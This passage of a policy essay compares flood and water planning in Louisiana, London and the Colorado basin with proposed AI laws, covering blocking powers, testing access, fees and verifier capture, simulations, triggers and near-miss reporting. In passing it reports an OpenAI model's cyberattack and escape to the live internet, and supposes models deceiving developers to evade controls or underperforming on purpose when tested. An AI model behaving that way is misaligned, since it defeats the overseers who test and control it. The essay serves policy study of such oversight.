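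CPRA gave cost, permit problems and continuing lawsuits as its main reasons for cancelling Mid-Barataria. Brook (2025), in *‘He really turned the tide’*, reported that Governor Jeff Landry also argued that so much fresh water would destroy fisheries and "break" Louisiana's culture of shrimp and oyster harvesting. The head of the state's oyster task force was one of those suing. The Army Corps suspended the project's permit in spring 2025 and accused the previous state administration of having "deliberately withheld information", according to The Waterways Journal. But the suspension followed the state's own order to stop work, so the state was partly responsible for the permit problem.

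In April 2026, nine months after the cancellation, Landry gave legislators new reasons for it. He wrote that the river was carrying far less sediment than before, and that the basin would probably turn into open water by around 2070 with or without the diversion. LSU Law's *Louisiana cancels Mid-Breton Sediment Diversion Project* (2025) also judged the diversions unlikely to build land, even in the long run.

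In *Landry Administration Writes Off Barataria Basin While Offering New Justification*, Bourg and Renfro (2026), two conservation scientists who supported the project, disagreed. They cited the project's environmental review, which projected 17,259 acres of new wetland after 30 years and 13,400 after 50, even if the sea rose quickly. Landry's forecast for the basin assumed a sea level rise of two metres, whereas the higher scenario for the state's 2029 plan is 0.81 metres by 2080. They also pointed out that the state's alternatives depend on sediment from the same river.

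In 2002 the Army Corps built a much smaller diversion in the same basin, Davis Pond, to keep salt water out, and it has been building land by accident. *Louisiana's accidental blueprint for restoring its coast* (Baurick, 2026) describes a tour guide pointing out a place where three feet of water had shrunk to three inches. This makes it harder to argue that diversions can't build land there, but it does not settle whether Mid-Barataria was worth the money. At $3 billion, each acre still there after 50 years would have cost about $224,000, compared with $169,000 under the 2023 budget.

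### How the cancellation got past the plan

An adaptive plan should let an agency cancel a project whose cost has risen by a third, particularly if the money could protect more people elsewhere. CPRA's chairman, Gordon Dove, defended the cancellation on similar grounds in DredgeWire's *CPRA Chairman* (2025). The possibility that CPRA made the decision outside its planning process is more worrying than the cancellation itself.

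CPRA's annual plan for the 2026 financial year apparently did not reflect what the agency's leaders intended for Mid-Barataria. The plan included more than $500 million for building the diversion, but the leaders were already working to end the project while legislators were considering the plan, according to Restore the Mississippi River Delta's *Annual Plan Moves Forward. Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion Left Behind*. The coalition wanted the diversion and is not impartial, but the cancellation came within weeks of the new financial year, which is consistent with its account. The coalition also complains that CPRA announced the end of Mid-Breton without presenting data or consulting the public.

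CPRA ended the project through an agreement with the oil spill trustees. It could instead have put the new cost and sediment figures into its simulation models, published the results and asked legislators to approve a revised plan. That might well have led to the same cancellation, but outsiders could have checked the reasons.

Legislators had a chance to object to the cancelled diversions. On April 8, 2026, a Senate committee postponed its vote on the next annual plan after questions about the cancellations, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *2026 Regular Session* (2026). CPRA (2026) announced on April 27 that both houses had then passed the plan unanimously. Rejecting it to protest the cancellations would have put 143 other projects at risk.

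Stable funding protected restoration in general, but not the Mid-Barataria diversion, which planners had ranked among the most important projects. Any unspent Mid-Barataria money stays available for repairing the oil spill's damage in Louisiana, so the state can't move it to roads or tax cuts. CPRA now intends to build the smaller diversion at Myrtle Grove, along with land bridges and barrier islands.

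### The Thames: repairs finished, walls still to raise

The Environment Agency has kept fairly well to the early part of its Thames plan. Between 2015 and March 2025, it and its contractors carried out the first ten years of work, worth more than £450 million, repairing or replacing walls, gates and pumps along the estuary. The agency itself reports that the programme improved flood protection for more than 34,000 homes and saved £110 million through more efficient working.

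However, these works were mostly maintenance. The first deadline for raising defences is 2040, when some walls downstream of the Thames Barrier must be 30 to 60 cm higher, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. Some upstream walls must be about 50 cm higher by 2050. The agency therefore hasn't yet faced a deadline for raising the walls.

A better early test is whether the owners of the walls start in time. The Environment Agency now allows 10 to 15 years to plan the downstream work, up from five, so planning has to begin by about 2030. The agency must also secure land for a new barrier by 2050. Until it chooses an option, it needs rights to the land for every option, in an area where many other people want to build.

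The plan's advisers doubted that goodwill would be enough. In 2023 they asked the environment secretary to give the plan legal force in land-use decisions and to find a long-term source of money, according to Hassall (2023). They also wanted a review of how to maintain and fund the defences that the Environment Agency does not own. The agency reported that people who responded to its consultation also asked who would pay and what laws would ensure that the work happened.

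The condition of the defences adds to the pressure. Most were still in good condition in 2021 but were deteriorating faster because of climate change, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews* (2021). Unnamed officials have since said that frequent closures of the Thames Barrier hindered proper repairs, according to RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026).

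### What research on these plans can settle

Most studies of planning under deep uncertainty are case studies, often written by people who worked on the plans. RAND, for example, built Louisiana's Planning Tool, and people who worked on the Colorado analysis wrote several accounts of it. These writers know what happened in the meetings, but they have less reason to write about plans that went nowhere. A comparison of many plans, including forgotten ones, would be better evidence.

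The second review of the Army Corps study is useful because outsiders wrote it about a disappointing result. The reviewers wanted the Corps and the state to agree on one plan and a few urgent projects, and warned against another long and expensive study. They also criticised the "piecemeal" federal laws governing work on the coast. They asked for better estimates of uncertainty, but more analysis alone would not have met their main objections.

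Success may also have produced some of the conditions. The conservation coalition argues that Louisiana's scientific planning won public confidence, which helped the state secure more than $21 billion. The state's first master plan did come before the oil spill and its settlements.

Fear may instead explain most of what the water plans achieved. Katrina, the drought on the Colorado and London's history of floods made the dangers easy to understand, which gave politicians a reason to support the planners. But the Army Corps study also followed Katrina, and the disaster was not enough to turn that study into a plan.

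### How much each condition seems to matter

| Condition | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Legal duty to plan | Helpful, not necessary |
| Power to carry the plan out | Probably necessary when unwilling people must bear the cost |
| Simulation model | Some way to estimate results is necessary; the value of great detail is unproven |
| Money | Necessary for building; a long guarantee is helpful, not necessary |
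| Revision cycle | Helpful, especially with an expiry date; not shown to be necessary |

The Thames plan shows that an agency can adopt a plan and carry out ten years of repairs without a specific legal duty. Louisiana's law still seems to have helped, since it made the state choose projects while the Corps was listing alternatives. The case that agencies need power is strongest on the Colorado, where Interior's compulsory cuts extended roughly as far as its authority and no further. That case will look weaker if riverside owners on the Thames raise their walls on time without new laws.

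Planners can't compare results across futures without some way to estimate them, so this condition is almost part of the method's definition. The Thames planners managed with calculations far simpler than hundreds of river traces, and the Corps' more elaborate calculations did not lead to a plan.

Building a levee takes money, but the funding does not have to be guaranteed decades ahead. The Environment Agency finished its repairs with funds that ministers set a few years at a time. Mid-Barataria failed even though the settlement covered its full 2023 budget, but the later increase in cost did strengthen its opponents' argument.

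Regular reviews helped the Environment Agency notice that it needed to raise the upstream walls 15 years earlier than planned. The Colorado evidence favours an expiry date over an open-ended duty to plan. Louisiana had six-year and annual cycles, but neither made CPRA reopen its analysis before cancelling the largest project in the plan.

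## Which missing conditions could be built for AI

Legislators can deliberately create several of the four conditions, and these would probably help produce a good plan for AI, though even meeting all four would not guarantee one. Louisiana created its coastal authority within three months of a catastrophe. The Netherlands set up something similar without a recent flood disaster of its own, but took over three years.

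### Three months in Louisiana, three years in the Netherlands

Before 2005, one Louisiana department restored marshes and another dealt with levees, although levees depend partly on healthy marshes. Hurricane Katrina struck on August 29, 2005, and Rita less than four weeks later. That November, legislators passed Act 8 in a special session. The act turned an existing wetlands board into CPRA and required it to plan for restoration and hurricane protection together.

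The rest of the agency took longer to build. Voters amended the state constitution in 2006 to reserve offshore oil revenue for the coast, and legislators approved the first master plan in 2007. The staff of the two departments did not move into a single office until 2009.

The Dutch passed their first Delta Act in 1958, five years after a North Sea flood killed 1,836 people. It authorised specific dams and barriers. In 2007, two years after Hurricane Katrina, the Dutch cabinet asked a committee how the country could cope with rising seas over the next century and beyond. The committee reported in September 2008, and a new Delta Act, which deals with planning rather than specific works, took effect on January 1, 2012.

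Under the act, the Delta Commissioner draws up a yearly programme of flood and freshwater measures, which the minister sends to parliament with the national budget each September. A separate Delta Fund provides more than €1 billion a year, and its budget sets out planned spending over a decade ahead. The commissioner can't order a province to build anything, and parliament can still change the amounts, but a government that wants to neglect its flood defences has to do so publicly.

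The Dutch could probably act without a new disaster because they already had regional water authorities, some dating from the Middle Ages, that levied their own taxes. AI has no comparable authorities, and legislators have mostly reacted to incidents. In July 2026, after a cyberattack by an OpenAI model, House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

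Drafting a law evidently takes less time than passing one. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced their FRONTIER Act that same month, seven weeks after they published a longer draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Yet none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Louisiana's legislators moved faster, but they were acting just after a city had flooded.

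### A right of access and a power to block

AISI and its American counterpart can test an AI model only if its developer agrees, and AISI lost access for 17 days as a result. Three serious proposals now before Congress would change this in the United States. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous AI models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

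| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government staff inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Tests against government safety standards, also before internal use |
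| Stage in early December 2026 | Revised version | New Senate bill | Discussion draft |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their AI models take against other people. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow and require a minimum of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

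A power to block needs limits, because the official who holds it may be wrong or under political pressure. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Congresswoman Lori Trahan has since revised, had fairly careful limits. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which had to involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

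Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with almost the same figures. Under the draft, the government could block an AI model's release or use only if the danger was imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

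Drug regulation is a precedent for checking a product before it goes on sale. Reformers introduced a stronger American drug bill in 1933, but it made slow progress until a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in 1937. The following June, Congress passed a law requiring companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could normally start selling the drug.

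An AI law could copy that default. A developer would give evaluators access for 60 days before releasing a frontier model or letting its staff use it widely. It could then go ahead unless the regulator had given written reasons to stop. Keeping ten evaluators at each of five companies, at $300,000 a person, would cost the regulator $15 million a year, excluding computing power. That is one and a half times the American testing center's present budget.

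The main difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to show that a frontier model is safe. Officials who can't define "safe" may block the wrong models or approve everything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the most important evaluations and audits in OpenAI's 2026 proposal for a federal framework relied on methods that did not exist. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, agrees and argues that this is a reason to license private verifiers, since someone has to develop the tests quickly.

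A regulator doesn't always need a complete science of safety to justify stopping a model. On September 20 an evaluator inside OpenAI could have seen that a model had reached the live internet, which the company's safety case had assumed was impossible. A regulator could begin with cases like this, where a developer's stated assumption turns out to be false, and add limits on dangerous abilities once the tests improve.

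A regulator also needs an office to use its powers. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the July bill for barely defining the office that would implement it. Louisiana's coastal authority existed on paper for more than three years before the state merged the staff.

### A duty to plan, and Britain's promised bill

The power to block has received more attention than the duty to plan. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, comes closest to creating such a duty. It would give the Energy Department 360 days to send Congress a detailed recommendation for overseeing advanced AI, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. (MIRI is a research organisation that thinks superintelligence could destroy humanity.) The options for oversight include licensing, a new agency and "adaptive governance".

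Legislators could make that duty more like Louisiana's. The department would have to compare several policies across a published set of possible futures, hold hearings and choose one plan. Congress would then have to vote on the plan by a fixed date. An agency that isn't required to choose may produce only a list of options, as the Army Corps did with its 27 alternatives. A planning team of 20 people would cost about $6 million a year, at the same $300,000 each. The plan could be out of date by the time Congress voted on it, so it should probably set duties and leave the technical details to the regulator.

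Before it won the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, repeated the idea more vaguely. Ministers postponed the bill in 2025. More than two years after the speech, AISI still had no legal right to test a model.

A short British act could establish AISI in law, give it access to frontier models before they go on sale in the UK, and require ministers to respond to its findings. Parliament could pass it before settling how to regulate AI more broadly. The cost to AISI would be modest because it already has testers, but ministers who want AI investment may be reluctant to risk delaying British launches.

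### Fees and the problem of choosing your own inspector

Drug and nuclear regulators get much of their money from the companies they oversee. In 1992, after people with AIDS and others had complained for years about slow approvals, Congress first let the FDA charge fees for reviewing new drugs. The fee for a full application now exceeds $4 million, and fees pay for most of the agency's drug reviews. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, has to recover nearly all of its budget through fees.

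Fees could support an AI regulator fairly easily. The Great American AI Act, the longer draft that preceded FRONTIER, included $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, plus licensing fees from verifiers, according to ArcaMax. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that FRONTIER's heaviest duties apply to roughly five companies. If those companies split $100 million a year equally, each would pay $20 million a year, or $60 million over three years. In the July version, a company reached this tier only if it had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, so the fees would add at most 0.6% to that spending.

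A regulator funded by fees would still depend on Congress, which has to let an agency spend the money. During the 2025 government shutdown, the FDA could continue work that earlier fees had paid for but could not accept new drug applications that required a fee.

The more serious problem is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. In return for their fees, drug companies got deadlines for the FDA's decisions. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA's analysts disputed the data. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry, so companies can regularly ask for faster decisions.

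Capture is a greater risk when a company chooses its own inspector. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The July version of FRONTIER also let each of the largest developers hire its own verifier. The government would license the verifiers and congressional auditors would report every year on their independence, but a developer might still not renew the contract of a verifier that found too many problems.

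An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way around this. Factories there hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported levels just below the legal limit when the real levels were higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to change the rules for some of 473 factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

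An AI law could require the arrangement used in Gujarat. Developers would pay into a common pool, and the regulator would assign verifiers at random and repeat a sample of their tests. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model properly, so the regulator would have few to draw from, and some of them also want work from the developers. But the arrangement would cost little more than letting companies choose their own verifiers, and the evidence from Gujarat is stronger than the evidence for most AI governance proposals.

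A dedicated fund would protect the money for longer, as Louisiana's oil spill settlement does. A fund of about $3.3 billion, earning 3% a year above inflation, could pay out $100 million a year indefinitely. But Congress rarely gives up control of so much money in advance, and an institute with a guaranteed income could become complacent without anyone noticing for years.

### A public simulation model with rival versions

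British law once required the Treasury to keep a computer model of the economy and let members of the public run it with their own assumptions for a reasonable fee. The same law, the Industry Act 1975, also required the Treasury to publish forecasts at least twice a year and analyse its errors from time to time.

An AI version could begin with the same duties. A public body would maintain the shared program, its data and a list of policies to compare. Anyone could change the assumptions, as they can on Reclamation's Colorado website. Universities, developers and their critics would build rival versions and run the same policies through them. Climate scientists already work this way. The projections Reclamation converted into river flows came from a project in which research centres run the same experiments on different models.

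The most useful output would be a list of disagreements that affect the choice of policy. In the invented example, compulsory outside testing remained the best policy as long as it scored more than 20 out of 100 in the worst future. If it scored at least 30 in every rival version, officials could ignore the remaining differences. If the scores ranged from 5 to 60, the government would know what research to fund next.

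Developers would have to supply data that outsiders can't collect:

| Data | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Computing power used for training and internal research | How fast capabilities may grow |
| Share of AI research that AI models do themselves | Whether progress will speed itself up |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | What an attacker could do with a model |
| Misuse attempts that the company detects and blocks | How attackers react to safeguards |
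| Time taken to find and fix serious faults | How long a new rule takes to work |

Legislators have already proposed collecting some of this. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the American testing center, which the bill calls by its earlier name, CAISI, to track how much of the research behind later models AI systems carry out, according to the Office of Congressman Whitesides. The 2025 Senate bill would go much further by making developers hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers produced in training that make a model work) on request, or pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A policy simulation would need only summary figures, and officials would be wise not to collect weights that a spy could steal.

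Statistical agencies usually protect companies' secrets by publishing only totals, but this works badly with five companies. Each could subtract its own figure and learn what the other four had spent in total. The public might therefore get ranges, while approved researchers use the exact numbers.

A team of 30 modellers would cost about $9 million a year, nearly the American testing center's whole budget. Critics could reasonably object that the models would give false precision, because officials may treat a guess as a finding when it comes from a government computer. The duty to publish errors would help, but only after the team had made some errors and published them.

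Modellers should probably start with a narrower subject than "AI policy". Cybersecurity is a good candidate because defenders keep records of when researchers discover a software flaw, when attackers first use it and when companies repair it. A simulation could estimate how delaying an AI model's release by 60 days would change the number of unrepaired flaws. Within months, modellers could compare that estimate with what happened.

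### Triggers that leave time to act

The Thames planners allow for the years it takes to raise a wall. An AI trigger needs a similar allowance, because officials take time to write a rule and companies take time to obey it. If an ability doubles at a steady rate, the arithmetic is:

trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(months needed to respond ÷ months per doubling)

Suppose officials want stronger security rules in force before AI models can complete cyber tasks that take a human expert 64 hours. The table shows how long the tasks models can complete would be when officials have to start work on the rules, using AISI's two estimates of the doubling time and a slightly faster one.

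| Months per doubling | 12 months to respond | 18 months to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 23 hours | 13 hours |
| 4.7 | 11 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 4 | 8 hours | 2.8 hours |

Most of the SAFE AI Act has an 18-month wait before it applies. With that wait, and if the length of work models can do doubles every four months, officials would have to begin when models could do less than three hours' work for the rules to apply by the 64-hour mark. If they began at the 64-hour mark, models would be able to do about 1,450 hours' work by the time the rules applied. Officials could shorten the wait by writing the rules in advance and bringing them into force when the indicator reached the agreed level.

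The law should also specify what people must do when a trigger is met, or the trigger will only be a warning. For example, the regulator could have 30 days to apply the prepared rules or publish its reasons for not doing so. Running a handful of tests every quarter would cost much less than testing every new model in full.

Companies have a reason to keep an indicator just below its trigger, and could do so by testing a model without its best tools. An AI model may also perform badly on purpose if it recognises the test. Independent testers and secret test questions would make cheating harder. Several indicators would be safer than one but would produce more false alarms. Officials who have imposed costly rules because of a false alarm may hesitate the next time.

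### Learning from near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential system for reporting such mistakes, run by NASA, which does not punish pilots. A pilot who reports promptly gets some protection from penalties, though not for accidents or crimes.

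AI developers have the same problem, since a fault that one company discovers may also exist in its competitors' models. Among the American proposals, the June draft's definition would have covered some safety incidents that had not yet caused harm, unlike the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July version of FRONTIER added cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happened outside a planned test and showed that the risk had materially increased.

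A good system would probably have two reporting channels. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the regulator, which could punish them. Staff could report near misses in confidence to a separate body, which would remove the names and send the lessons to every developer. The confidential channel can be fairly cheap to run, as it is in aviation, because most of the work is reading reports. However, airlines do not compete by keeping their safety methods secret, whereas a report of a near miss at an AI developer may reveal how it trains its models. There are also so few AI developers that it would be easy to guess which one had the problem.

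### A short legal clock and two existing science panels

The Coronavirus Act 2020, which Parliament passed within a week of the bill's introduction, required the House of Commons to vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary powers. Most of the powers expired after two years. These short intervals suited a situation in which nobody could predict the next year. But in September 2020 MPs renewed the powers by 330 votes to 24 after about 90 minutes of debate, so scheduled votes can still involve very little review.

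An AI law could require a public review every six months and expire after three years unless legislators renewed it. Each review would be short and cover an agreed list of indicators, incidents and simulation results. The duty to report incidents should be permanent, because otherwise a deadlocked legislature could accidentally end it by failing to renew the law. Companies would complain, with some justification, that they could not plan products around rules that might expire in three years.

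Two international bodies could supply much of the evidence. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and AISI provides the secretariat. Its experts published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, over American objections. The panel must summarize the evidence every year.

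Neither body can force a government to act, but a national law could require ministers to respond to their work. Under Britain's Climate Change Act, ministers must respond to the independent Climate Change Committee's progress report by October 15 each year. A similar clause could give ministers 90 days to respond to each edition of the International AI Safety Report and say which policies they would change. Panels that need agreement from many countries tend to be cautious, so the regulator should still be free to act on newer evidence.

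American states could also revise their rules before Congress did. The June draft would have blocked some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, while placing a legal duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act would instead let states set stricter rules. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Companies would then face more than one set of rules, but California could respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress.

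### A river does not read the plan

AI developers react to rules, whereas the Colorado River's flow does not change when the Bureau of Reclamation publishes a rule about low flows. If a law covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a company may train one with slightly fewer and improve its performance by other means. If strict testing begins in 18 months, every company has a reason to release its next model before then.

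The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a simulation fitted to past behaviour can fail when the government changes its policy, because people change their behaviour in response. A simulation of an AI rule could make the rule look much better than it is if it assumes companies will carry on as before. Modellers can include some reactions, but they have to guess how inventive the companies' engineers and lawyers will be.

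People also react to water plans. Farmers sue, cities drill wells, and families build houses behind a new levee because it makes the land seem safe. But water follows the same physics whatever the plan, so a large part of the simulation stays valid. AI planners have nothing as stable to simulate, except perhaps the supply of chips and electricity over a year or two.

The lack of a long record will also be hard to fix. Tree rings gave Reclamation evidence of a sixteenth-century drought, but there was no earlier AI industry to leave such evidence. Near-miss reports would start a record now, though mostly of models from the past few years, which may be a poor guide to a model that does most of its developer's research.

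No government controls all AI development. The seven Colorado River states can take their disputes to the US Supreme Court, but American and Chinese regulators have no comparable court for disputes about AI. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, no government can reliably get them back.

Countries have sometimes managed a shared river well without a common government. In November 1986, a fire at a Sandoz warehouse near Basel sent tonnes of pesticides down the Rhine and killed fish for hundreds of kilometres. Less than a year later, the countries along the river agreed on a joint clean-up programme. They already had a commission for the Rhine, and everyone could see the dead fish. Governments might find it harder to agree on an AI danger they could not measure, especially if each feared the others would cheat.

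More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Office of Congressman Whitesides. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Ways to check whether other countries were keeping an agreement would be among the most valuable of these tools.

### What could exist by the end of 2028

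| Condition | A legislature could supply it within about two years | Needs research first | May stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Access for testers, a time-limited power to block, a duty to plan | Standards for when a model is safe enough | Authority over every major developer |
| Money | Fees, a common pool for verifiers, funding for several years | A reliable estimate of what good testing costs | Money that no later legislature can touch |
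| Simulation | Reports of key data, a simple public program | A simulation good enough to rank policies | A long record to check it against |
| Revision | Incident reports, near-miss reports, review dates | Trigger levels that are hard to cheat | Triggers that every major government obeys |

Two years is possible but tight. The current American bills will probably lapse when this Congress ends, so their sponsors would have to start again. If the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in June 2027 and kept its 18-month delay, most of the measures would take effect in December 2028. The July version of FRONTIER gave officials 180 days to write each of three main sets of rules, which is a more useful schedule if the office has enough staff to meet it.

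Legislators could also require reporting first. Companies can report incidents and basic data soon after a law passes because they already hold the information. Those reports would help researchers set triggers and build a simulation. A law that waited for good simulations would leave modellers without the data they need to build them.

Much of the design work doesn't need a new law. AISI or the American center could publish a trial set of indicators next year, and outside researchers could build the first simple simulation with public data. Louisiana's planners had a list of projects ready when the oil spill money arrived, and American reformers had a drug bill ready in 1937. If another AI incident gives legislators a reason to act quickly, they will probably use whatever draft is available, even if a developer wrote it.
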